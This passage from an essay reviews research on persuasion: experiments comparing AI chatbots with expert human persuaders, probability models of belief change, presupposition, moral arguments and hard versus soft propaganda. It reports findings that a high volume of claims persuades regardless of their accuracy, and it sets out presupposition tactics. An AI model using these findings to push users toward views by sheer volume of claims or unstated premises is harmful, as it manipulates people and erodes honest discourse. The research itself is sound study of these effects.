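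On immigration, conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported its side by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Changes in this share are not comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. A conversation also takes much longer than a short video, so the result does not show that AI persuades more for the same amount of attention. In the second experiment, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share by 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. Claude models were also the most persuasive overall in the first experiment, and Grok 4 was the least.

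An instruction to use information, copied from Hackenburg and colleagues, made no overall difference. It helped Claude and Grok somewhat but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20 points to 11. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the older GPT-4.1 had also done 4 points worse with the instruction. The gains are less certain, since Claude's gain in the first experiment was under one point and could easily be due to chance.

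A language model then rated 4,790 of the conversations on ten features. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not shift opinions more. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. Chen and colleagues warn that the urging may not have caused the shift, since a chatbot may suggest a petition only to someone who already seems convinced.

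These results limit what we can conclude from the 2025 experiments. Facts seem to help, but telling a model to focus on them can reduce its use of other things that also help. Newer models may also already use so many facts that asking for more adds little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a newer model given the same persuasion prompt made about 2 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments.

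### AI against expert persuaders

If supplying a lot of information gives AI an advantage, that advantage should be clearest against people, who type much more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The people being persuaded did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they rated a British policy proposal before and after a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

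| Persuader | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instruction to use information | About 14 |

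All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching led them to write more and cite more facts, but the gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

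The researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about a minute and a half, instead of instant replies of nearly 300 words. The AI then lost about 4 points and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Speed and length therefore account for its lead over the best-prepared humans. Some of that lead may also come from the rules, since human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with ready-made answers might do better.

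In the fourth experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence. The AI had instructions to describe what a donation would achieve, and O'Keefe thinks desirable consequences of this kind make an argument strong. Every version of the AI argued this way, so the experiment cannot show that this is why it succeeded.

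Dense information may also be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on actions such as signing a petition, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act.

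### Number of claims and quality of claims

Across 13 groups of human and artificial persuaders in the 2026 experiments, the number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so in these conversations, at least, truth added little to a claim's persuasive power. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

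Making more claims had diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12, but the unrestricted AI's effect was less than one and a half times as large. The number of claims also cannot fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI with well under half as many claims, so either their claims were better chosen or they persuaded partly by other means.

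Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or listening also did as well as those who relied on facts. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own methods and probably chose the ones they were good at.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one reason that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The supporter of free tuition might read twelve facts about fees and change her mind because of the one about rents. Or she might remember none of them but still think that the other side has researched its case well.

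People who simply count arguments are using what the elaboration likelihood model calls a cue. Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1984 that this can happen by giving students three or nine arguments for a proposed exam, either strong or weak. Students whom the exam would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who would have to take it were more persuaded when strong arguments were added and less persuaded when weak ones were. Nobody seems to have repeated this with a chatbot, although one could easily add weak claims to some conversations and strong claims to others.

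The limited evidence does not fit very well with the idea that a long list of information works purely as a cue. People who knew more about the issue should have been better able to see through a long list, but the AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among them, at more than 5 points. Attacking the source also has a limited effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned people that ChatGPT was politically biased before it corrected their economic misconceptions, and the warning weakened the correction by only 28%.

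The model also predicts that opinions formed by careful thought last longer than those based on cues, so durability is another test. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4. If people had accepted the AI's claims with less thought than the humans', the AI's effect should have faded faster, and there was no sign of that. But the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so the comparison is imprecise. It may matter more to a campaign that at least 85% of each effect had gone.

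### Informative style and moderate positions

*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, concludes that chatbots persuaded most when they were calm, relied on evidence and acknowledged people's concerns. Experiments support the claim about evidence, except for some models. It is less clear that calmness helped, because the experimenters did not compare polite chatbots with rude ones. A chatbot that delivered 37 facts along with insults might persuade less, as Velez and Liu's results suggest, or the facts might persuade people despite the insults.

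Some indirect evidence suggests that a cool, factual manner helps AI persuade. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages shifted views even on polarized issues such as an assault weapons ban. The AI's messages were more persuasive to readers who thought the author factual, logical and dispassionate. However, readers may have credited the author with those qualities because they already found the message convincing.

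A persuader can be restrained without being tentative. The AI systems that beat the debaters used fewer emphatic words such as "completely" than human persuaders did, but also fewer hedges such as "perhaps", and neither habit explained their lead. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, opinions moved less when the chatbot hedged or admitted drawbacks, and less still when it rebutted what the person had said. Opinions appear to have moved more when it offered a compromise or affirmed the person's concerns.

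For a theory of moderate argument, the compromise result is the most interesting of these, because a compromise is usually closer to the listener's position. But a chatbot may offer a compromise to someone who is already giving ground and rebut someone who is not. In that case, the listener's willingness to move shapes the chatbot's wording, rather than the other way around.

The experiments also don't show whether a moderate position persuades more than an extreme one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the wage under discussion was always $15, so a chatbot that defended it successfully may have done so largely because of its facts and not at all because the figure was moderate.

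The experiments show that people can be persuaded to support positions they initially oppose. Of the participants who began by opposing the proposal in the 2026 experiments, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 26.5 points on people who initially disagreed, compared with 15.9 points overall. Opponents have more room to move towards agreement. The issues were also mostly not central to people's lives, so a committed campaigner might respond differently.

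Argyle and colleagues also asked whether people who moved towards their opponents' position came to think better of those opponents. On immigration, they were no more willing to see the other side as reasonable or deserving of respect. Respect increased only in the conversations about schools, where the AI had often appealed to tolerance.

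## How accepting a shared premise changes other beliefs

The chatbots in these experiments seem to have persuaded people largely with facts. A persuader can also start from something the listener already believes and argue that it leads to a conclusion she did not expect. Moderate arguments often work this way. If the listener rejects the conclusion, she has to give up her original belief or deny that the conclusion follows from it. However, most experiments suggest that people who change one belief seldom revise others on their own. They are more likely to do so when someone points out that their beliefs conflict.

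### What it costs to reject a conclusion

The calm essay on tuition can start from a claim that the supporter of free tuition accepts, that poorer students deserve the most help, and then give reasons why means-tested fees would help those students more than free tuition does. If she rejects this conclusion, she can stop believing that poorer students deserve the most help, deny that the fees would help them more, or put up with beliefs that contradict each other.

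Suppose an author wants to close every public university because education is a private investment and nobody should pay for anyone else's. To accept this, a reader who believes that a decent society provides university would have to give up that belief. She would also lose her downstream beliefs, meaning those she holds partly because of it, such as her support for student grants. She can reject the argument without changing any of her beliefs, because it already conflicts with them.

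An extreme proposal can also start from a shared premise. For example, someone could argue that the state should abolish private schools because poorer students deserve the most help. The distance between a position and the listener's view therefore doesn't determine whether the argument uses premises she accepts, although arguments for closer positions often do.

The easiest way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is usually to deny that it follows from the premise. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave people a plain statement, an "if-then" statement and the conclusion that followed from them, and then contradicted the conclusion. People gave up the "if-then" statement more readily than the plain one. The woman will probably still believe that poorer students deserve the most help, but decide that means-tested fees would not help them because the government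 would spend the savings on something else. A persuader who starts from a shared premise therefore still has to defend the step from that premise to the conclusion.

### A formula for premises and conclusions

In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people's beliefs are related in roughly the way that logic requires, with each belief held to some degree between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Robert Wyer later extended the idea, as Wyer and Albarracin explain in *Belief formation, organization, and change* (2005). For a premise A and a conclusion C, the extended formula is

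P(C) = P(A)·P(C|A) + P(not A)·P(C|not A)

P(A) is how likely the person thinks the premise is. P(C|A) is how likely she would think the conclusion is if the premise were true, and P(C|not A) is how likely she would think it is if the premise were false. Wyer added the last term because a conclusion can be true for reasons unrelated to the premise. His version predicted people's beliefs more accurately than McGuire's, according to *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change* (1970).

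Suppose A is the claim that most of the money for free tuition goes to families who would have paid anyway, and C is the claim that means-tested fees would help poorer students more. The woman would give C a probability of 0.8 if A were true and 0.2 if it were false. At first she gives A a probability of only 0.3:

P(C) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The calm essay then raises her belief in A to 0.6:

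P(C) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Her belief in the premise has risen by 0.30 and her belief in the conclusion, C, by 0.18. A further conclusion, D, is that the country should introduce means-tested fees. She would give D a probability of 0.7 if C were true and 0.4 if C were false, since the fees would also save public money. Her belief in D therefore rises from 0.51 to 0.57, an increase of just over 0.05 before rounding.

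The effect shrinks at each step because of a rule that follows from the formula:

change in P(C) = change in P(A) × [P(C|A) − P(C|not A)]

The difference in brackets is 0.6 for the first link and 0.3 for the second, so 18% of the original change reaches D (0.6 × 0.3). The whole change would reach D only if each belief depended entirely on the one before it. If the difference is zero, the person sees no connection between the two beliefs, and changing one should not affect the other.

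The formula also shows why it helps to start from a premise the reader accepts. Suppose an author explains how the savings could pay for rent, without trying to change anyone's belief in A. This raises P(C|A) from 0.5 to 0.8, while P(C|not A) stays at 0.2. For a reader who already accepts A, giving it a probability of 0.9, belief in the conclusion rises from 0.47 to 0.74. For a reader who gives A a probability of only 0.2, it rises from 0.26 to 0.32, less than a quarter as much.

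We can calculate in the same way how much rejecting a conclusion should lower belief in the premise. Suppose the first reader, now at 0.9 for A and 0.8 for P(C|A), becomes certain that C is false but keeps the links as they are. The probability of A being true and C false was 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of both being false was 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. To be consistent, she must lower her belief in A to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. She can avoid this by changing the links, and Elio and Pelletier's results suggest she will.

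### How well people follow the formula

Wyer's experiments tested the formula with abstract claims, invented stories and real events. People rated each belief from 0 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities, and the formula was typically accurate to within 0.05. *A Cognitive Model of Argument* (2016) says a similar model from the 1970s successfully predicted whether people accept persuasive claims.

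The fit is impressive because people make each estimate separately and rarely know any probability theory. But the formula is a law of probability, which any consistent set of beliefs obeys. Rough consistency at one moment does not show that a message about a real political premise will change people's belief in the conclusion.

McGuire gave students messages that argued for a premise without mentioning the conclusion that followed from it. Belief in the conclusion also rose, but by less than logical consistency required. Some of the adjustment seemed to take time, which he compared to inertia. If he was right, an experiment that measures opinions only minutes after a message will miss part of its effect.

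McGuire also thought that people hold inconsistent beliefs because they seldom think about them together, so just asking about related beliefs should lead people to adjust them. He called this the Socratic effect. In 1972 Rosen and Wyer asked people about sets of related beliefs twice, a week apart, and found the answers more consistent the second time. Wyer and Albarracin conclude that a persuader can change beliefs by drawing attention to what people already know, without giving new information.

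Henninger and Wyer found the increase in consistency only among people who rated the conclusion before the premises. Those who rated the premises first gave consistent answers from the start, apparently because it is easier to fit a conclusion to premises one has just accepted than to fit premises to a conclusion. An author may therefore do better to get readers to agree with the premises before stating the conclusion. Norenzayan and Kim found the Socratic effect among Westerners but not among Asians, which suggests that it depends on culture.

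### Effects on neighbouring opinions

A message can also change opinions on topics it doesn't mention, which psychologists call lateral attitude change. In 2015 Tina Glaser and her colleagues distinguished two forms. In generalization, the message changes opinions on its own topic and on related ones. In displacement, it changes only the related opinions. For example, the woman might reject means-tested fees because she distrusts the politician proposing them, but become more favourable to means-tested bus passes, where that reason doesn't apply.

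If displacement were common, an extreme message that seemed to fail might still change other opinions. The best-known evidence is a 1997 study in which Alvaro and Crano gave people an argument against letting gay men serve in the American military and attributed it to a minority within the participants' own group. The argument did not change opinions on military service, but it changed opinions on gun control, which participants associated with military service without noticing.

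Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral Attitude Change*, tried to extend this result with 180 people in Germany. Some read five strong arguments against an unconditional basic income, attributed to either 20% or 80% of students at their university. Both groups then viewed a basic income less favourably than the control group did. Opinions did not change on four other topics, including inclusive schooling and quotas for women in senior management, so the researchers found no generalization. They could not properly test displacement because the arguments attributed to a minority had changed opinions of a basic income directly.

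A change of opinion on one topic seems to spread to another only when the two are closely connected. *Lateral Attitude Change on Environmental Issues* (Cruz, 2016) describes two experiments in which people received messages for or against action on climate change. Their opinions on recycling changed too, but not their opinions on vegetarianism, gun control or mandatory vaccination. Similarly, an argument about tuition fees might affect opinions on student grants but not on hospital charges.

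Thinking harder might strengthen these connections. In *Extended Persuasion* (Bustos, Paredes and colleagues, 2025), 213 students listed good or bad aspects of the Mediterranean diet and then gave their opinion of overweight people. Their opinions of the diet and of overweight people were related only among students who had listed more thoughts. In a second study, 157 people memorised a number of 3 or 11 digits and then read a message for or against coffee. Their opinions of coffee predicted their opinions of chocolate about twice as strongly when they had the short number, which left them freer to think.

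This shows that thinking strengthens the relationship between two opinions, but not that it makes a message's effect spread further from one to the other. The coffee message affected opinions of chocolate, but the effect was not significantly larger among people who could think more. In the diet study, the thoughts students listed had no clear effect on opinions of overweight people. People also have lasting reasons for liking or disliking coffee and chocolate, and thinking may just lead them to report both opinions more carefully.

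### Whether political opinions move together

Political scientists have asked the same question about belief systems, which are sets of political opinions that go together. Someone who opposes public spending on trains may also favour lower taxes. One opinion might lead to the other, or the person might have picked up both from the same party. Researchers can test this by changing one opinion and checking whether the others change too.

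*Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) tested this with newspaper opinion pieces. Participants read either no article or one of four, each criticising a different target: public funding of transport infrastructure, the tax system, government health care for veterans, or the regulation of Wall Street. All four articles argued that the government is wasteful or gets in the way of markets. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic. Two of the three samples were ordinary Americans recruited through the online services Mechanical Turk and Lucid. The third was an elite sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance.

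The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, as well as how closely people's opinions on different topics were correlated.

| Sample | People | Correlation between topics | Effect on the article's topic | Effect on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

Of the 48 effects on the articles' own topics, 39 were statistically significant. Of the 144 effects on other topics, only 9 were significant, about 7 of which would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Coppock and Green originally reported that 1.4% of the direct effect spread to other topics. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* changes this to −1.7%, with a plausible range from −8% to 6%, but the conclusion is the same. Follow-ups after ten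 days and after a month found no delayed spread, contrary to what McGuire's idea of inertia would suggest.

The result for the elite sample is less conclusive than the others. If the whole correlation of 0.22 arose because one opinion caused another, about 22% of the direct effect should have spread to opinions on the other topics. The plausible range for that sample was −26% to 26%, so the result does not rule out that explanation. Coppock and Green also did not measure whether readers came to believe that government is wasteful in general. A reader could accept that one railway wastes money without concluding anything about veterans' hospitals.

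Their other experiments tested opinions that were more closely connected. In one, they asked whether employers should be allowed to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and for some participants they specified employers with "deeply held religious convictions". This raised agreement by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, but it did not make people more willing to excuse officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples.

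In an experiment, Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White changed the vertical scale of a graph to make a rise in American income inequality look large or small. The steeper graph increased by 26 percentage points the share of people who believed that inequality had risen. When the experiment was repeated, the increase was 23 points. In both experiments, the graph's effect on whether people considered the economic system fair was small and not statistically significant.

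Someone can believe that inequality has risen and still think the system is fair, because she thinks those who got richer earned it. In the formula, her P(C|A) and P(C|not A) would be nearly equal, so accepting the premise should not change her opinion of the system. Her unchanged opinion would not show that she fails to reason from premises to conclusions. Wyer asked people about these links between beliefs, whereas Coppock and Green had to assume that people saw them. The psychologist Mark Brandt's work supports measuring them. According to the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, he found that the connections people make between their own beliefs predict opinion change better than correlations across society do.

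Telling people that two topics are connected does not seem to be enough to make a change in their beliefs about one spread to the other. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, 2,414 Americans read facts about income inequality and social mobility (people's chance of moving up or down in society). The facts strongly affected the beliefs they addressed and no others, even when participants also read that the two issues were connected. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (Keskintürk, 2025) describes such spread as "regularly tested, and rarely found", and says that most researchers who look for it leave their results unpublished. Published work may therefore make spread look more common than it is.

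Day and Fiske (2017) suggest that people tolerate large differences in income partly because they assume almost anyone can rise. In their studies, people who thought Americans had ample opportunity to change their place in society were more likely to defend the status quo (PsyPost, 2017). This fits the idea that belief in social mobility is a premise behind many people's support for the system, though people who already like the system may also be inclined to see more opportunity in it.

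In Coppock and Green's paper, changes in belief spread most clearly to other issues when the researchers confronted people with a contradiction. About a quarter of participants gave inconsistent answers about public spending, mostly by preferring a smaller government with fewer services but wanting more money for education. The researchers pointed this out to a random half of them. Among those who preferred a smaller government, people told about the contradiction then wanted less spending on five other items, such as defence and health care for poor families, than people who weren't told. The difference was about 0.16 on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five).

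People may hold consistent opinions because they reasoned their way to them or because they wanted to avoid looking foolish. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) reports that some people know their opinions don't match an ideology and hold them anyway. Others give more consistent answers after being reminded what liberals or conservatives are supposed to think. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians hold consistent opinions partly because colleagues and commentators criticise them when they don't.

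An author who wants to change a downstream belief should therefore argue for it openly instead of hoping readers will infer it. The calm essay would probably win little support for means-tested fees if it only showed that subsidies go to richer families.

### Claims that nobody states

An author can also rely on a premise without stating it. Linguists call such a premise a presupposition. For example, the question "When will the government stop subsidising rich families through free tuition?" presupposes that free tuition subsidises rich families. Someone who answers either "never" or "next year" accepts that premise. To challenge it, a reader has to object to something the author only implied, instead of answering the question.

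In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game. Speakers keep track of what they all take for granted, much as players keep track of the score. Unlike a baseball score, this record tends to adjust so that whatever someone has just said makes sense. Lewis called this adjustment accommodation. If a colleague says she has to pick up her sister from the station, her listeners accept that she has a sister without asking for proof. They can still object, but objecting takes effort and can seem rude.

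Experiments suggest that people absorb claims this way. In 1975 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed students a film of a car journey and asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, about 17% of these students said they had seen a barn, compared with about 3% of those whose question had not mentioned one. The experiment does not show that presupposing a claim works better than asserting it, because Loftus did not compare the question with a plain statement that there was a barn.

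Many people who read that Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark don't notice that it should be Noah. In a 1988 experiment by Brédart and Modolo, people noticed the mistake more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". The second sentence takes for granted that Moses took the animals and draws attention to their number.

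People have little reason to defend a view about barns or the Ark, and they may be more alert when a presupposition is insulting or contradicts an opinion they hold strongly. The supporter of free tuition would surely notice the phrase "subsidising rich families". The French readers who objected more to a straw man that began with "since" also seem to have noticed what the speaker was taking for granted. Listeners are probably least likely to question a presupposition that sounds like common sense to them, and an author who starts from shared premises has more such presuppositions to use.

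### Moral arguments that reach both sides

Shared premises may also help explain why some opinions spread through a society over decades. In 2019, Pontus Strimling and his colleagues compared changes in American opinion on 74 moral issues with the kinds of argument that people thought could justify each side. Positions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness tended to gain support, and the stronger the connection, the faster they gained it.

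Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives the example of same-sex marriage, whose supporters appeal mainly to fairness while opponents appeal to authority and purity. Change is slower on issues such as euthanasia, where both sides have powerful arguments. Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?* similarly contrasts gay rights with abortion rights and affirmative action, where questions of harm and fairness are less clear-cut.

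The proposed explanation is that nearly everyone cares about harm and fairness, while mainly conservatives give the same weight to authority, loyalty and purity. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested this by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about harm and fairness could persuade people across the political spectrum, while those about authority, loyalty and purity worked mainly on conservatives. Strimling calls this a built-in tilt in public debate (Institute for Futures Studies, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*).

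If arguments drive the change in opinion, it should be larger among people who discuss politics more. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found in two large American surveys that liberals who discussed politics often were more likely to hold liberal opinions on moral issues. Among conservatives there was little association, perhaps because the arguments they hear move them in both directions. This does not explain why conservatives have also become more liberal over time. People who discuss politics often may also differ from others in education or political interest, so the surveys cannot establish that discussion changed their opinions.

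The historical pattern has other possible explanations. Support for gay rights may have grown because more people found out that a friend or relative was gay, and the fairness argument for same-sex marriage may be easier to think of now that the position is popular. The experiment is better evidence that arguments work when they match what listeners care about, though it covers only short-term effects. Its result also seems to conflict with the finding that moral reframing made chatbots less persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. Perhaps appealing to a value adds little to an argument when the persuader does it only because the listener holds that value, and more when the value gives a real reason for the position.

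Same-sex marriage also shows that a position does not have to be moderate to benefit from a shared premise. Few Americans supported it in the 1980s, but its supporters could appeal to a principle of equal treatment that most of their opponents accepted.

### When both sides share a mistake

When two sides argue from a shared premise, they leave it unexamined. The supporter of free tuition and the writer of the calm essay both assume that money is the main obstacle keeping poorer students out of university. She concludes that nobody should pay fees, and he concludes that poorer students need help with rent. If the main obstacle is instead that poorer pupils leave school without the grades they need, neither proposal would do much about it, but neither side would have a reason to look for the evidence. They would check each other's figures on subsidies and rents, because those are the claims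 in dispute.

People seem to reconsider a judgement more often when they know that others reject it. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit. Some then saw what share of Reddit users had disagreed with them, but not the users' reasons. They changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in the control group. The experiment did not examine the premises of political arguments, but it suggests why people might not reconsider a premise that nobody around them disputes.

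The formula shows how much belief in a conclusion can depend on such a premise. If someone gives the premise a probability of 0.9, and the conditional probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2, her belief in the conclusion is 0.74. If she learned enough to lower the premise to 0.4, her belief in the conclusion would fall to 0.44. Two people who drew opposite conclusions from the same mistaken premise could both be wrong by this much, and they might never discover it, even in a long, courteous debate.

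A similar problem could arise if many people consult the same AI models and those models assume the same mistaken premise. Someone with an extreme position is more likely to attack the premise, because it weakens the case for what they want. For example, a writer who wants to close every public university may be wrong about that but still be the only person in the debate to ask whether cost is what keeps poorer students out.

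## Crude propaganda compared with plausible slanted content

The experiments described so far showed every participant a message, but outside an experiment, a message has to reach people before it can change their minds. The claim that plausible slanted content shifts public opinion more than crude propaganda therefore combines four claims: people believe it more, more people see it, platforms are less likely to remove it, and respectable sources are more likely to share it. The evidence is strongest for reach, although most of it comes from one study of vaccine stories on Facebook. Experiments on belief have mixed results. There is some indirect evidence about respectable sources, and the claim about removal is mostly inferred from how fact-checking works.

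### Whether people believe it more

Researchers who study authoritarian governments call crude messages "hard" propaganda and subtler ones "soft" propaganda. Soft propaganda includes credible-looking news, but also television dramas and viral videos, so it only partly overlaps with plausible slanted content. For example, a drama about a foreign invasion can be soft propaganda without being moderate or offering reasons.

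In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, the political scientist Haifeng Huang (2018) tested three real examples of hard propaganda on 598 Chinese internet users. One group read a poem by an editor at the state news agency Xinhua that idolised China's leader, Xi Jinping. Another read an editorial that attacked a property tycoon for criticising the government, in language reminiscent of the Cultural Revolution. A third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a New Year television show that people in China had widely ridiculed. The control group read no propaganda.

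| Message | Effect on opinion of country and government (scale 5 points wide) | Effect on willingness to protest (scale 1 point wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem | −0.31 | −0.07 (weakly significant) |
| Editorial | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Report on the television show | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.06 (weakly significant) |
| All three combined | −0.19 | −0.07 |

All three messages favoured the government, but none improved people's opinion of it, even among those who were most sympathetic at the start. The television report lowered opinion the least, probably because its language was the blandest. The average drop was small, less than 4% of the scale.

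This is backlash, which large experiments on political arguments rarely find. Huang may have found it because Huang asked people about the sender. Someone who reads absurd praise of a leader can reasonably think less of the government that published it. Huang's main questions did not cover whether readers believed the messages, such as the claim about the 95%.

Huang's experiment had no soft message for comparison. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, compared the two styles in December 2022, just after the Chinese government had abandoned its "Zero-COVID" lockdowns. They showed 3,314 people excerpts from Xinhua reports. The soft excerpt cited health officials and medical experts, who said the Omicron variant was now no more dangerous than seasonal flu. The hard excerpt ordered the country to reopen, in wooden, threatening slogans. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter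 appearing together in the sky.

The soft excerpt raised support for reopening by 0.245 points, on a score built from three 7-point questions, and the hard excerpt raised it by 0.165. The difference could easily be due to chance. Yang and Zhu conclude that the change in the official position mattered more than the style. They also suspect that some people had wanted to reopen all along and now felt more comfortable admitting it, in which case the excerpts may not have changed those people's minds.

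Giving reasons also lowered the government's ratings when it later changed its position. Two more groups read a November excerpt defending the lockdowns and then the December excerpt in the same style. People who read experts' reasons for the lockdowns followed by experts' reasons against them rated the government's handling of the pandemic 0.16 points lower than the control group did. Contradictory slogans did not significantly lower ratings. Readers can notice when a government contradicts its own reasons, but slogans contain no reasons to compare.

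Soft propaganda can change attitudes. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, showed more than 6,800 people in China real nationalist videos from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreign countries, and the hostility was still there up to a week later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. But the videos did not change their views of the Chinese government's performance. The study is poor evidence that moderate argument persuades, because the videos were slick and rousing rather than calm and well reasoned.

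Stiffer formats can also persuade. Huang mentions that Chinese citizens often dislike and mock the state's evening television news. But in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, Pan, Shao and Xu (2020) made videos that closely resembled state news and found that viewers' opinions moved towards the policies in them, with effects lasting up to 48 hours.

A study in Singapore best supports the idea that people believe plausible content more. Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, gave 900 adults false claims about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, or an unrelated text. Some versions looked scientific, with a formal tone, structured reasoning and invented statistics. Some used capital letters and exclamation marks to accuse the media, platforms and governments of censorship. Every version of the claims was false, so the experiment tested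 the effect of looking plausible separately from accuracy.

Without the accusation, readers found the scientific-looking version more credible than the plain one (*d* = 0.38), and about as credible as the unrelated text. Adding the accusation removed most of this advantage. The scientific-looking version without the accusation made people less willing to eat genetically modified food, but it did not reduce their intention to get vaccinated. Singaporeans generally trust their institutions, which may have limited the effect. The tone, reasoning and statistics always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

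### Propaganda as a display of power

Governments may spend so much on crude propaganda, even though it persuades few people, to show how strong they are. A government that can fill every screen with messages nobody believes must control a lot of money and people, and citizens who notice this may conclude that protest is hopeless. The last column of Huang's results fits this explanation, since people thought less of the government after reading its propaganda but were also less willing to protest against it.

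Huang had developed the idea in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a study of students at a Chinese university, who had to take courses in political education. Only 8% of them said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively, according to a blog post about the study. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. They also tended to think the government was strong, according to a summary by UC Merced, Huang's university.

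The blog post compares such courses to Trajan's Column in Rome, an example from the historian Paul Veyne. A carved frieze of 184 scenes winds up the thirty-metre column, and nobody on the ground can make out most of them. Veyne thought the column impressed people by its size and excess, whether or not they could follow the story.

The student study's results could have other explanations. Students who remember more may be better at judging how strong a government is. Huang's later experiment addressed this by assigning the propaganda at random, but it relied on what people said they would do. Fear may also have kept some participants from saying they would protest, but frightened participants would probably have hidden their low opinion of the government too.

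Yang and Zhu found that hard propaganda does not always deter protest. People who read only the slogans ordering the country to reopen were not significantly less willing to protest against a local lockdown than the control group. They were also more likely to think the state would see such a protest as rightful, because the slogans signaled that the central government was on their side against local officials. Only people who read slogans for the lockdowns and then slogans against them were significantly less willing to protest. Yang and Zhu suggest that a government looks especially powerful when it can reverse itself so openly.

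The account applies best to governments that can punish their readers. An anonymous foreign website has no such power to display, so its crude messages must serve some other purpose if they do not persuade. Even when a government is the source, some crude propaganda has simpler explanations. Huang points out that officials used to old-fashioned methods may find it easier to produce than subtle propaganda. He also thinks it creates future problems for the government, because citizens who obey a government they despise may stop obeying when it looks weak.

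### Who sees it

A message that persuades few of its readers can still have a large effect if enough people see it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, put this into a formula:

total effect = number of people who see a story × average effect on each of them

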